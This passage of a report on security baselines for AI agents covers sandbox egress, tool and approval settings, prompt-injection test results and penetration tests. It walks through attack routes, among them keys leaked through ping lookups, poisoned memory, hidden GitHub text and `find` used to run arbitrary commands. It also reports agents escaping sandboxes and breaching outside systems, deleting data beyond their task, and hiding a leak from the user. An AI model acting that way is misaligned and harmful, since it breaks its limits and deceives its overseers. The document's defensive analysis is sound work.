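None of these defaults covers every route out of the sandbox. Codex has a separate setting for web search, which by default returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of permitted hosts does not apply to the built-in web fetch tool, and local tool servers run outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running the whole session inside a container or virtual machine.

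Filtering by the text of a command is weaker still. A Claude Code rule that allows the download program `curl` to contact `http://github.com/` does not match the same address with `https`, and a ban on `curl` does not stop a script from opening its own connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack on Claude Code that used `ping`, a command for testing whether a machine is reachable. Claude Code allowed `ping` without approval, and a planted instruction made the agent put secret keys into the name of the machine to look up. The lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server.

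### Tools and their versions

Each tool expands what an agent can do, and a deployer can restrict which tools it may use. For Claude Code, an organisation can list the MCP servers that its employees may connect. According to the description reproduced in PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, an undefined list imposes no restrictions, while an empty list blocks every server. A scanner that treated the two as the same would confuse no restrictions with a complete block.

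Codex always asks for approval before it calls an MCP tool that its author has labeled destructive. This helps when authors label their tools honestly, but the author of a malicious tool could leave out the label.

Many MCP servers are packages that the agent's computer downloads when it needs them. A baseline would require the configuration to pin each package, which means naming an exact version, such as 1.4.2. If the configuration gives only the package's name, the computer may run different code next month, and anyone who takes over the package can choose that code. The package may also load other packages, which need a separate file that records their versions.

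### Approval prompts

By default, Codex sends its approval requests to the user. An administrator can instead send them to a second AI agent for review.

In March 2026, Claude Code still started in manual mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called "a safe default". Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch, citing tests in which auto mode's classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. Auto mode is now the default for interactive work on all plans, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data. Scripts that run Claude Code without a person present also start in manual mode, and any action that needs approval fails unless someone has allowed it beforehand.

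A baseline written in spring would have given the wrong default by autumn. It might also have required manual approval just as the developer concluded that manual approval was the less safe choice.

The classifier works from dozens of written rules. By default, it blocks actions such as deploying to production systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and disabling security tests. An administrator can print the full list with one command, so a baseline could require particular entries. Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that these limits may be lost when a long conversation is shortened, and recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

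### Memory, limits, logs and stopping

Memory settings determine what an agent carries from one task to the next. Kim and colleagues distinguish agents with no memory, agents that remember only the current session and agents with persistent memory. The four open-source agents keep persistent memory in ordinary text files. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, a planted instruction got into the app's stored memories, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker. A rule could require a person to confirm anything an agent saves from outside material, or require persistent memory to be off for tasks that do not need it.

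Limits on time and spending restrict how much an agent can do before someone checks on it. Agents like the four in the study already have a maximum number of steps. This prevents endless loops but not large bills, since a single step can rent a hundred cloud machines. The right limits depend on the task. An hour is plenty for fixing a test but far too short for the overnight research runs that some companies give Claude Code, so a baseline could require limits and let deployers set the values.

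Logs are needed to reconstruct what an agent did, though they do not restrict what it can do. Codex exports activity records only if the deployer turns this on. The records then include tool results and every approval decision, and show whether a person or the configuration made each decision. The text of users' requests stays hidden by default because it may contain confidential material. Pirch and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied write a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. They recommend storage that lets the agent's software add entries but not change old ones.

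Someone also has to be able to stop a run. In Claude Code, a user can ban a tool during a session, and the ban applies from the agent's next action. Since an update this year, an administrator who disables auto mode also ends it in sessions that are already running. Previously, those sessions kept auto mode until they finished. The agent also goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. These thresholds are fixed. If no user is present, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. A rule for unattended agents would need to require a way to end the run itself.

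### What people configure in practice

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined agent configurations in public GitHub repositories. Their main sample consisted of 2,660 setups, meaning repositories with at least two kinds of agent component. Three findings concern security:

| Configuration | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
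|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skill with broad advance approval for tools | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |

A skill is a reusable set of instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. At least one of the three was present in 409 setups (15.4%). For MCP packages, the 24.5% figure is more informative because a setup without MCP servers has no versions to fix.

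The researchers, most of whom work for Red Hat, examined declarations in files and did not measure whether anyone ran the configurations or came to harm. They also searched for repositories that advertise their agent tooling, so the shares may not hold for private companies.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that permissions are much looser on people's computers than in shared projects. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, but they are direct counts of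 settings. Claude Code stores "don't ask again" approvals in a local settings file, which a scan of public repositories would probably miss in most cases.

The study of repositories also shows how hard it is to write a correct check. The scanner counted broad permission for `find`, a program that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. A second program, written to verify the first, made the same mistake. Claude Code still asks before it runs `find` in that way, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. As with the faulty checks for Windows, anyone writing an agent baseline would have to test the rules on the product and retest them as new versions come out.

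### A draft rule on egress

The table illustrates a possible rule for Codex in the format of a CIS Benchmark. A community would have to test the rule before publishing it.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Ensure that commands run by the coding agent can reach only approved hosts |
| Description | The setting determines which hosts a command can contact from the sandbox |
| Rationale | If planted text misleads the agent, it cannot send code or keys directly to an unlisted host |
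| Impact | Downloads and tests that need an unlisted host will fail. Approved hosts can still receive data |
| Audit | 1. Check that the sandbox mode is `read-only` or `workspace-write`. 2. Check that network access is off or, if it is on, that the network proxy is also on and allows only approved hosts. 3. From inside the sandbox, request a page from an unlisted host and check that the request fails |
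| Remediation | Leave network access off, or apply the settings below |
| Default value | Network access off, which passes |

A company whose agent needs one package server could use this configuration:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "packages.example.com" = "allow" }
```

The second step of the audit is easy to get wrong. If network access is on and the proxy is off, commands can reach the whole internet, even if the file lists allowed hosts. A scanner that checked only for the list would pass this configuration. An entry of `*` would also defeat the rule, because it allows every public host. The third step catches such mistakes by testing what the sandbox does. Codex includes a command for running a program inside its sandbox, so an auditor can run this test without involving the model.

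The rule still leaves a choice about approvals. In its usual mode, Codex can ask the programmer to let a blocked command through. A stricter Level 2 version could set the approval policy to `never`, so the command fails.

Now suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers' emails, looks up orders and requests refunds. It needs perhaps three hosts: the model provider, the order system and the helpdesk. The shop can list them in advance, and the list will rarely change. The agent probably runs on a server, so the shop can enforce the list with its own firewall. The auditor would inspect the firewall's rules and repeat the test from the agent's server. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, which gives developers general advice for agents that run code, likewise recommends allowing outbound traffic only to approved endpoints.

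The rule is easier to apply to the support agent than to the coding agent, but it achieves less. A support agent's most likely leak is an ordinary reply containing another customer's address, and it would leave through the helpdesk, which is on the list. In all four open-source agents, researchers could extract one user's data from another user's conversation. The shop would also need rules that let the agent open only the current customer's records and write only to that customer.

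### Settings that are dangerous together

The main objection to a baseline for agents is that the danger often lies in a combination of settings. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on production systems.

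Nothing was lost, because the tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild. But no control would have distinguished them from a table of customer orders. The authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security products for coding agents, and the underlying records are confidential. This one anonymous case shows clearly how the problem arises, but not how common it is.

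A baseline that scores each setting separately would handle this badly. Suppose that it has one rule requiring approval prompts and another forbidding production credentials:

- Ana has switched prompts off, but her agent runs in a disposable container with no credentials. She fails one rule.
- Ben's agent can reach the production database, but he sees a prompt before each command. He also fails one rule.
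- Cem's agent can reach the database and does not ask. He fails two.

Ana and Ben get the same score, although Ana's agent has no production table to delete. Cem's score has only one more failure, but his is the only agent that can delete a production table before anyone sees the command.

A baseline could include a conditional rule that an agent running without approval prompts must not have production credentials. This works for combinations that people already know about, but it needs information from outside the agent's settings file, because a scanner would have to find every credential on the computer and work out what each one gives access to. Kapner and colleagues tried something similar by searching for setups in which a credential could flow to the network. Their program flagged six repositories, but one was a false match and the other five merely sent a key to the service that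 had issued it.

A better approach is to set a few values that limit the damage regardless of the other settings. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, with temporary permission for changes and separate authorisation before anyone alters the structure of the database. With a read-only credential, `DROP TABLE` fails in all three cases. But the two developers had a legitimate reason to delete their temporary tables, and they would have had to request access. People who switched off prompts to save time may not tolerate that for long.

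### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

The second objection is that agents do not have fixed needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares them with phone apps. The developer of an Android app knows what it is for and can declare the permissions it needs when someone installs it. An agent's purpose comes from each user's request, which may change partway through the task. The agent also combines tools as it works and follows links to websites nobody anticipated. If a programmer asks it to find out why a payment library fails, the answer may be on the library's website, in a discussion forum or in a stranger's bug report. A short list of allowed hosts would block some of these sources, and a list long enough to include them all would hardly restrict the agent.

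Some requirements are also hard to turn into settings. For example, "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in a given conversation. A configuration file can name a folder or a host, but it can't specify what will be sensitive in each conversation.

### Profiles for classes of task

Community baselines already use separate profiles for servers and workstations. An agent baseline could have profiles for different classes of task, and the operating system, a proxy or another system could enforce them regardless of what the model outputs. GitHub already has separate internet settings for the Copilot agent that writes code and the one that reviews it, and Codex lets users save a group of settings as a named profile.

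Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven dimensions, among them how far the agent can trust its inputs, how sensitive its data are and what actions it can take. They give three levels for each, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations. Nobody could maintain that many profiles, but a handful might cover the most common tasks. Three could look like this:

| | Code repair | Customer support | Web research |
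|---|---|---|---|
| Outside material | Approved packages | Customers' messages | Any website |
| Sensitive data | The project's code | The current customer's records | None |
| Actions | Edit the project and run tests | Reply and request refunds | Write a report |
| Egress | Listed hosts | Listed hosts | Any host |
| Memory | Current session | Current case | Current session |

The third profile partly answers the objection about unlisted destinations. If an agent must be free to visit any website, the profile can block its access to any data worth stealing. A planted instruction might still spoil the report, but it could not make the agent send out customer records it has no access to.

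A profile can fail even when it is enforced outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environments during internal training and evaluation, when some safeguards were switched off. The agents were allowed to use a shared service that supplied software packages, and they used it to send requests to the wider internet and to pass messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

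The position paper attributes this to an incomplete boundary and still favours enforcement outside the model. That reading is reasonable, but the draft rule on egress would not have prevented the problem, because the package service would have been on the list of approved hosts. A sound rule would also have to limit what an approved service can do. For example, a package server might be allowed to supply files it already holds, but not to fetch new addresses for an agent or store anything an agent sends.

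Someone also has to choose the profile. In the vignette, the work began as ordinary debugging and came to involve production databases. If the agent could switch itself to a profile with more access, so could an attacker who had misled it. If the developer has to switch, it is easiest to pick the widest profile in the morning and leave it on all day. The share of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks suggests that many people would. An organisation can prevent this by limiting which profiles its staff may choose, but it will then get more requests for exceptions.

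Claude Code users who turn on its sandbox have an alternative to fixed lists. In auto mode, the model names the hosts that a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the sandbox opens those hosts for that command only. This suits tasks whose destinations nobody can predict. But a model is then again deciding where data may go, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that an attacker can craft inputs to mislead a model that acts as a guard. A profile could combine the two methods by permanently forbidding some destinations and letting the classifier decide on the rest.

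The hardest case is a personal assistant that reads its owner's email, browses the web and sends messages. It has access to sensitive data, reads text from strangers and can communicate with anyone. Removing any one of these abilities would make it much safer but also much less useful. A profile could require the owner to approve each message to a new recipient, but like any approval rule, this would depend on the owner reading the request.

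## How well restrictions on agents hold in tests, and what they cost

A restriction could stop every attack by stopping all work, so testers need to measure two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The task completion rate is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes.

A limit's security benefit is hard to weigh against the work it prevents, because the limit can interfere with any task but helps only when a task is attacked. Suppose a new limit lowers attack success from 20% to 1% and task completion from 90% to 85%. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, the limit leaves about 260 more tasks unfinished for every hijacking it prevents. That may be worthwhile if a hijacked agent could leak a customer database, but not if it could only spoil a draft.

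### Trusting the model to resist

The least restrictive option is to rely on the model to ignore planted instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, a centre within NIST, showed how much the apparent risk depends on who writes the attacks. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks, to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and measuring their success on others. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

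Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed. For five harmful tasks, including running a malicious script and sending out a login code, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. The table shows the most and least resistant models.

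| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

The second row is more useful to a deployer because the attempts include participants' trial runs, and a real attacker can also keep trying until an attack works. Attacks succeeded against even the best model in about a third of the scenarios.

The competition was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models were tested, but participants did not see the models' names.

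Attacks also transfer between models. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time, while those that broke the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios against nine models. A deployer using a cheaper model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against a better one.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help users choose a model. A baseline could list acceptable models, but developers replace models so often that the list would need constant revision.

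Even when a single attack rarely succeeds, the success rate rises with repeated attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An automated attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. But 63% is still far too high for an agent that reads bug reports from strangers all day.

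Newer results are mixed. OpenAI reported in October that its model blocked 97.13% of indirect injection attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which would mean that about one attack in 35 got through. Two months earlier, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models on 147 adversarial scenarios set in company work, and every model failed most of them. The scores are not comparable because the tests used different attacks and tasks. Cohen and Segal also published their results through Alice, an AI safety vendor that benefits if agents look vulnerable, while OpenAI benefits if its model looks safe.

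Better test designs could narrow the gap. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time. Gray Swan has repeated its competition five times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also started a contest for attacks on production harnesses, which is closer to what baseline authors need because a deployer configures the harness and has little control over the model.

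The number of attacks in a test is a poor measure of its quality. Four of the competition's five most adaptable templates each came from a single participant. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times.

### Errors in the tests

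Some published rates are wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one set of hijacking tests and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent, though the software still counted them as attacks.

The software also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. For example, a user might ask an agent to look up a supplier in a database, while a planted instruction tells it to copy the suppliers' bank details from the same database. An agent that ignored the instruction and looked up the supplier would still have used the database tool, so the software would record a hijacking. When Shaw rescored the same recorded runs by what the agents had asked the tools to do, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

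For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the reported attack success rate had been 62.8%. In the corrected test it was zero, although the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks. Shaw does not conclude that the model is safe, because nobody had tailored the attacks to it. Anyone citing an attack success rate to support a rule should first check whether the attacks reached the model and what counted as success.

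### Limits outside the model

Researchers have tested two main kinds of limit on what an agent does with its tools. Progent checks each tool call against rules, which might let an agent send email only to addresses the user has named. CaMeL separates trusted from untrusted data. It labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels before a tool runs, so a policy can block a payment whose destination came from a stranger's email.

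Narisetty and colleagues collected the published results. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it is designed to stop. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it. CaMeL also used almost three times as much text in its exchanges with the model, which raises the price of every task.

These tests used attacks that existed before the defences did. Earlier defences, which tried to train the model to resist or to detect malicious text, had also scored well on fixed attacks. When other researchers tailored attacks to twelve of them, they broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company named LaunchSafe, therefore tried a tailored attack on Progent, using a small open model:

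| | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks, no Progent | 25.8% |
| Ordinary attacks, with Progent | 4.2% |
| Tailored attack, with Progent | 2.6% |

Tailoring the attack did not help. This fits the idea that fixed rules are harder to get around than a model's judgement, because an attacker who persuades the model must still find an action the rules allow. But the researchers tried only one handwritten attack on one weak model, and acknowledge that a stronger, automatically optimised attack might succeed.

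How much restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the task. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a newer set of tests with open-ended tasks in shopping, daily life and software projects, where the agent sometimes has to follow helpful instructions it finds while working. Nearly all the defences that had been almost perfect on older tests performed poorly on it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that with CaMeL, no attacks succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent completed no tasks. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks, and only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 user requests fully specify what the agent should do.

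Separating data by source therefore looks promising for narrow work, such as answering customers' questions about their orders, where someone can write the policy once and use it thousands of times. It is not ready to be the default for a general coding agent.

Any benefit from restrictions is hard to measure with a strong recent model. Shaw tested three restrictions on GPT-5.6 Terra, using 43 attacks and 52 ordinary tasks. The table shows the results as counts, converted from percentages.

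| Limit | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed checks on the content of each tool call | 1 | 3 |
| Only the tools the request seems to need | 0 | 3 |
| A second model reviews each call | 1 | 6 |

No limit could have prevented more than one attack, so the table cannot show which limit is best. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a fall in attack success from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per limit. The reviewing model did not improve security in this test and blocked 6% of legitimate calls. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a second model, but Anthropic built that one for the purpose, so it may do better.

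In the one successful attack, the agent sent the data to the attacker and then told the user only that the task was done, so a user who relied on the agent's own account would not have noticed the attack.

Companies increasingly have agents pass work to one another, which gives planted text more ways to spread. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes how Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents. No attack succeeded in their main test. In a separate test, the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards.

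### Two penetration tests

Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission, are better evidence of how companies' own agent systems hold up than experiments on simulated tasks can be. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests they carried out at IBM Research in 2025 on proprietary products.

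One product was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs reported on GitHub. It had two main protections, and both failed:

- **User approval.** The development team held that a user who tagged a bug report for the assistant had consented to everything it then did. But a report can contain text that GitHub does not display and the assistant still reads. Users were approving instructions they could not see.
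- **A list of permitted commands.** The assistant could run only commands that the team considered harmless. Some of them, such as `find`, can start other programs, so the researchers were able to run whatever they liked.

Once inside the assistant's container, the researchers could connect to their own server and reach storage that held copies of other repositories. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

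The other product was a platform on which customers build their own agents. It let agents run Python programs with few restrictions, on the assumption that customers would add safeguards before deploying them. When the researchers asked an agent for code that would give them control of its container, the model identified the code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The container did not limit outbound network traffic, held security certificates and internal addresses, and kept data from earlier sessions.

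Eykholt and colleagues recommend four basic controls for every agent deployment: a sandbox with minimal privileges and outgoing connections only to authorised destinations, access rules that depend on the task and the user, checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and logs of its steps. They did not report retesting with these controls in place. The case for limiting outgoing connections is still strong, because both break-ins relied on one that such a limit would normally block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports the same conclusion from a wider set of cases. It analyses eleven real attacks on agents, chosen to illustrate its argument, and finds uncontrolled movement of information in all of them.

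The IBM researchers also reviewed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and found that detailed rules can create new problems. OpenClaw's permissions apply at several levels, with a complicated order of precedence, and users who misunderstand them may weaken their protection without knowing it. An automated audit would not catch such a mistake if the written policy were valid but not what the user meant. The researchers would rather give developers ready-made, hardened sandboxes than expect every developer to become a security expert. CIS's Hardened Images offer a similar ready-made option for servers.

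### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks and recorded anything they did beyond them. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two pieces of obvious rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products in the example deleted the passwords.

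The full study covers 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, agents went beyond the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. In OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product around it, which is some of the best evidence that a harness's settings matter.

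The researchers kept only scenarios that could distinguish a careless agent from a careful one and ran the products with permission checks disabled, so these rates don't describe everyday work. They are most relevant to people who also bypass those checks, as happens at the start of a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. The study scored overstepping separately from task completion, so the lower figures for OpenHands don't show how much work it left waiting for an answer.

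When the request to Claude Code included a paragraph stating what the agent was authorised to do, the agent never exceeded its authority in the tests. Without that paragraph, it did so in 17.1% of otherwise identical scenarios. Qu and colleagues see including the paragraph mainly as a flaw in test design, because the agent no longer has to infer its limits. For a deployer, adding such a paragraph is also an easy precaution, though the model can still ignore it.

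*ScopeBench* (2026) is a harder test of such written limits, because an agent can finish its tasks only by breaking them. In one task, the agent has an ordinary employee's login to a helpdesk and can reassign a ticket only through a forbidden shortcut. An agent with permission to use any means took it. In some runs with written limits, the agent found the same shortcut and stopped. Research on the problem is only beginning. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July survey, lists a single study of it, the one by Qu and colleagues.

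Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

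The improvement is large, but it comes from the model, so a deployer who changes models could lose it. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, 3.1% understates the rate in real use. A properly built sandbox would prevent all three models from reaching those credentials.

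### What people approve

Approval prompts work only if people refuse the dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of prompts. This suggests fatigue but does not prove it, because most requests are probably harmless. If 100 prompts include two dangerous ones, a person who approves 93 may have caught both or neither. Anthropic later found that its classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did, which is more direct evidence, although Anthropic was promoting the classifier.

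Sandboxing can reduce the number of permission prompts, since an agent that cannot reach anything valuable has less to ask about. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% reduction in Anthropic's internal use. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the figure does not measure that.

The OpenHands results suggest that stopping an agent prevents mistakes, but the usage data suggest that people turn prompts off when they are interrupted too often. A baseline could address both findings by requiring prompts only for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending money. It would still have to ensure that the person sees all the assumptions the agent has made about the request, because users of IBM's GitHub assistant did not see all of them.

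### The settings ranked by evidence

The ranking below puts the best-supported settings first, based on how directly each has been tested, whether the result depends on a particular model, and what is known about its cost.

| Setting | Evidence | Use in a baseline today |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with restricted egress | Penetration tests and real attacks; anyone can test the block directly | Require |
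| No credentials beyond what the task needs | Penetration tests and incidents; an agent cannot use a key it cannot reach | Require |
| Rules on tool calls | Before-and-after experiments, one with a tailored attack | Require for narrow tasks |
| Separation of trusted and untrusted data | Good results on fixed tasks, none completed on open-ended ones | Offer as a stricter option for narrow tasks |
| Written statement of the agent's scope | One paired experiment | Recommend, alongside enforced limits |
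| Approval prompts | Fewer mistakes in one study; weak evidence that people read them | Reserve for serious actions |
| Review by a second model | Favourable results from a developer, no benefit in a small outside test | Leave to the deployer |
| Memory, fixed tool versions, time and spending limits, logs | Reasoning and individual cases | Decide by judgement |

Rules on tool calls have the best experimental results, but they come third because someone has to write them for each kind of task. The AgentDyn results show what can happen when the task is open-ended. A sandbox requires much less knowledge of the task. Testers also don't need hundreds of attacks to estimate its effect, because a program inside it either reaches a forbidden host or doesn't. The remaining risk is a route that nobody thought to block, like the package service in the OpenAI incident.

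The case for the top two settings is weakest on how much they disrupt ordinary work, because none of these studies measured how many ordinary tasks fail when a coding agent loses network access or works with read-only credentials. Developers of a baseline could find out fairly easily by running the same tasks with and without each restriction, and they should do so before making the stricter values a default for everyone.

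Settings in the bottom row may still belong in a baseline. Logs prevent nothing, but they are worth keeping because the hijacked agent reported only success. Using a fixed version number takes little effort. Similar reasoning supports much of the CIS Benchmarks, including the rule against root logins.

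## Who is drafting agent baselines and what would make one credible

The evidence favours running agents by default in a sandbox with restricted egress and with only the credentials the task needs. To turn these defaults into a baseline, somebody has to choose specific values, such as which hosts a coding agent may reach, and the companies that apply them have to trust that choice. Several groups published security documents for agents in 2026. Many of their authors work for companies that sell agent security, and the documents are much less exact than the rule against root logins.

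### Six tests from the history of hardening

The history of ordinary baselines suggests six tests for a new one:

- People with no product to sell make the final decisions, as they did for Windows 2000.
- The people who will have to live with the rules can take part, which few civilian administrators could do for the federal desktop settings.
- The rules give exact values, so that two auditors who examine the same machine reach the same answer.
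- Somebody tries the rules on real systems before they become final. NIST dropped some of the federal desktop settings after such a trial.
- A named organisation owns the text and corrects its mistakes.
- The owner revises the rules regularly and deletes those that have outlived their reasons, as Microsoft did with password expiry.

Few successful baselines would pass all six tests. A small group agreed on the Windows 2000 baseline, and DISA has no open community like the one at CIS. The military uses DISA's rules anyway because it has to. A voluntary baseline for agents has no such authority behind it, so it needs to do better on these tests. Exact values are the most urgent, since nobody can try out a rule, or argue about it usefully, until it has an exact value.

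### CIS extends its Controls

On 20 April, CIS (2026) published three guides covering language models, agents and MCP. It wrote them with Astrix Security, which specialises in the keys and accounts that connect AI systems to a company's other software, and Cequence Security, which protects applications and the interfaces between them. In July, CIS added a spreadsheet workbook in which organisations can assign responsibility for each recommendation and track their progress.

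The guides adapt an existing framework, the CIS Controls. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) interprets the framework's Safeguards for the part of a system that plans and calls tools. A company that already follows the Controls can cover its agents without learning a new framework. But the Safeguards mostly describe practices. Safeguard 4.1, for example, calls for a secure configuration process, so a company that applies it to Codex knows it needs secure settings but still has to decide whether commands may use the network.

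For ordinary software, CIS fills that gap with a Benchmark, which anyone can help write. A narrower group, experts from CIS and the two companies, wrote the agent guides.

The Gemini entry in NIST's catalogue shows that a configuration baseline can be written for an AI product. Writing one for a coding agent is harder because many of the agent's restrictions lie outside the product.

### Agent Baseline

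Agent Baseline is the most ambitious of the new documents. Docker, Keycard and Snyk published a draft of version 1.0 on 30 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 September. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, Keycard sells identity and authorisation, and Snyk sells security testing. The draft has 35 controls under six outcomes:

| Outcome | Controls | What the organisation should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
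| Discover | 7 | Know which agents are running and what they can reach |
| Constrain | 4 | Limit their components, files and network access |
| Authorize | 9 | Tie each action to an identity, a task and a limited grant of authority |
| Observe | 6 | Reconstruct what an agent did and for whom |
| Validate | 4 | Test agents and check their results |
| Respond | 5 | Stop an agent and cancel its access |

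Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) illustrates the outcomes with a customer-support agent. An attachment to a customer's ticket contains a hidden instruction to query the customer database and send the results to an outside address. Under Constrain, the network policy blocks the unapproved address. Under Authorize, the agent's temporary credential covers only the records needed for the task. The other outcomes help the company trace the attempt and shut it down.

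The example is a fairly easy case. The network policy would not stop a leak through an ordinary reply to the ticket. Protection would then depend entirely on how narrowly the company had defined the permitted records, which the draft leaves up to the company.

#### What the project disclaims

According to Agentpedia (2026), a website with guides for developers, the project's repository states that the draft is not a standard and has no certification programme, and it rejects claims of compliance. A separate file discloses that all three companies sell products in this area, and that Discover, Observe and Respond are less developed than the outcomes closer to those products. The CIS Benchmark for Debian discloses much less about its contributors' interests.

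The companies' promotion is less careful. Huszcza (2026) writes in *The Agent Baseline*, a post for Snyk, that the controls have permanent identifiers readers can cite in audit findings. According to Agentpedia, however, the identifiers can change until version 1.0 is final, so an auditor who cites control AUT-04 from the draft should also cite the exact version.

#### How exact the controls are

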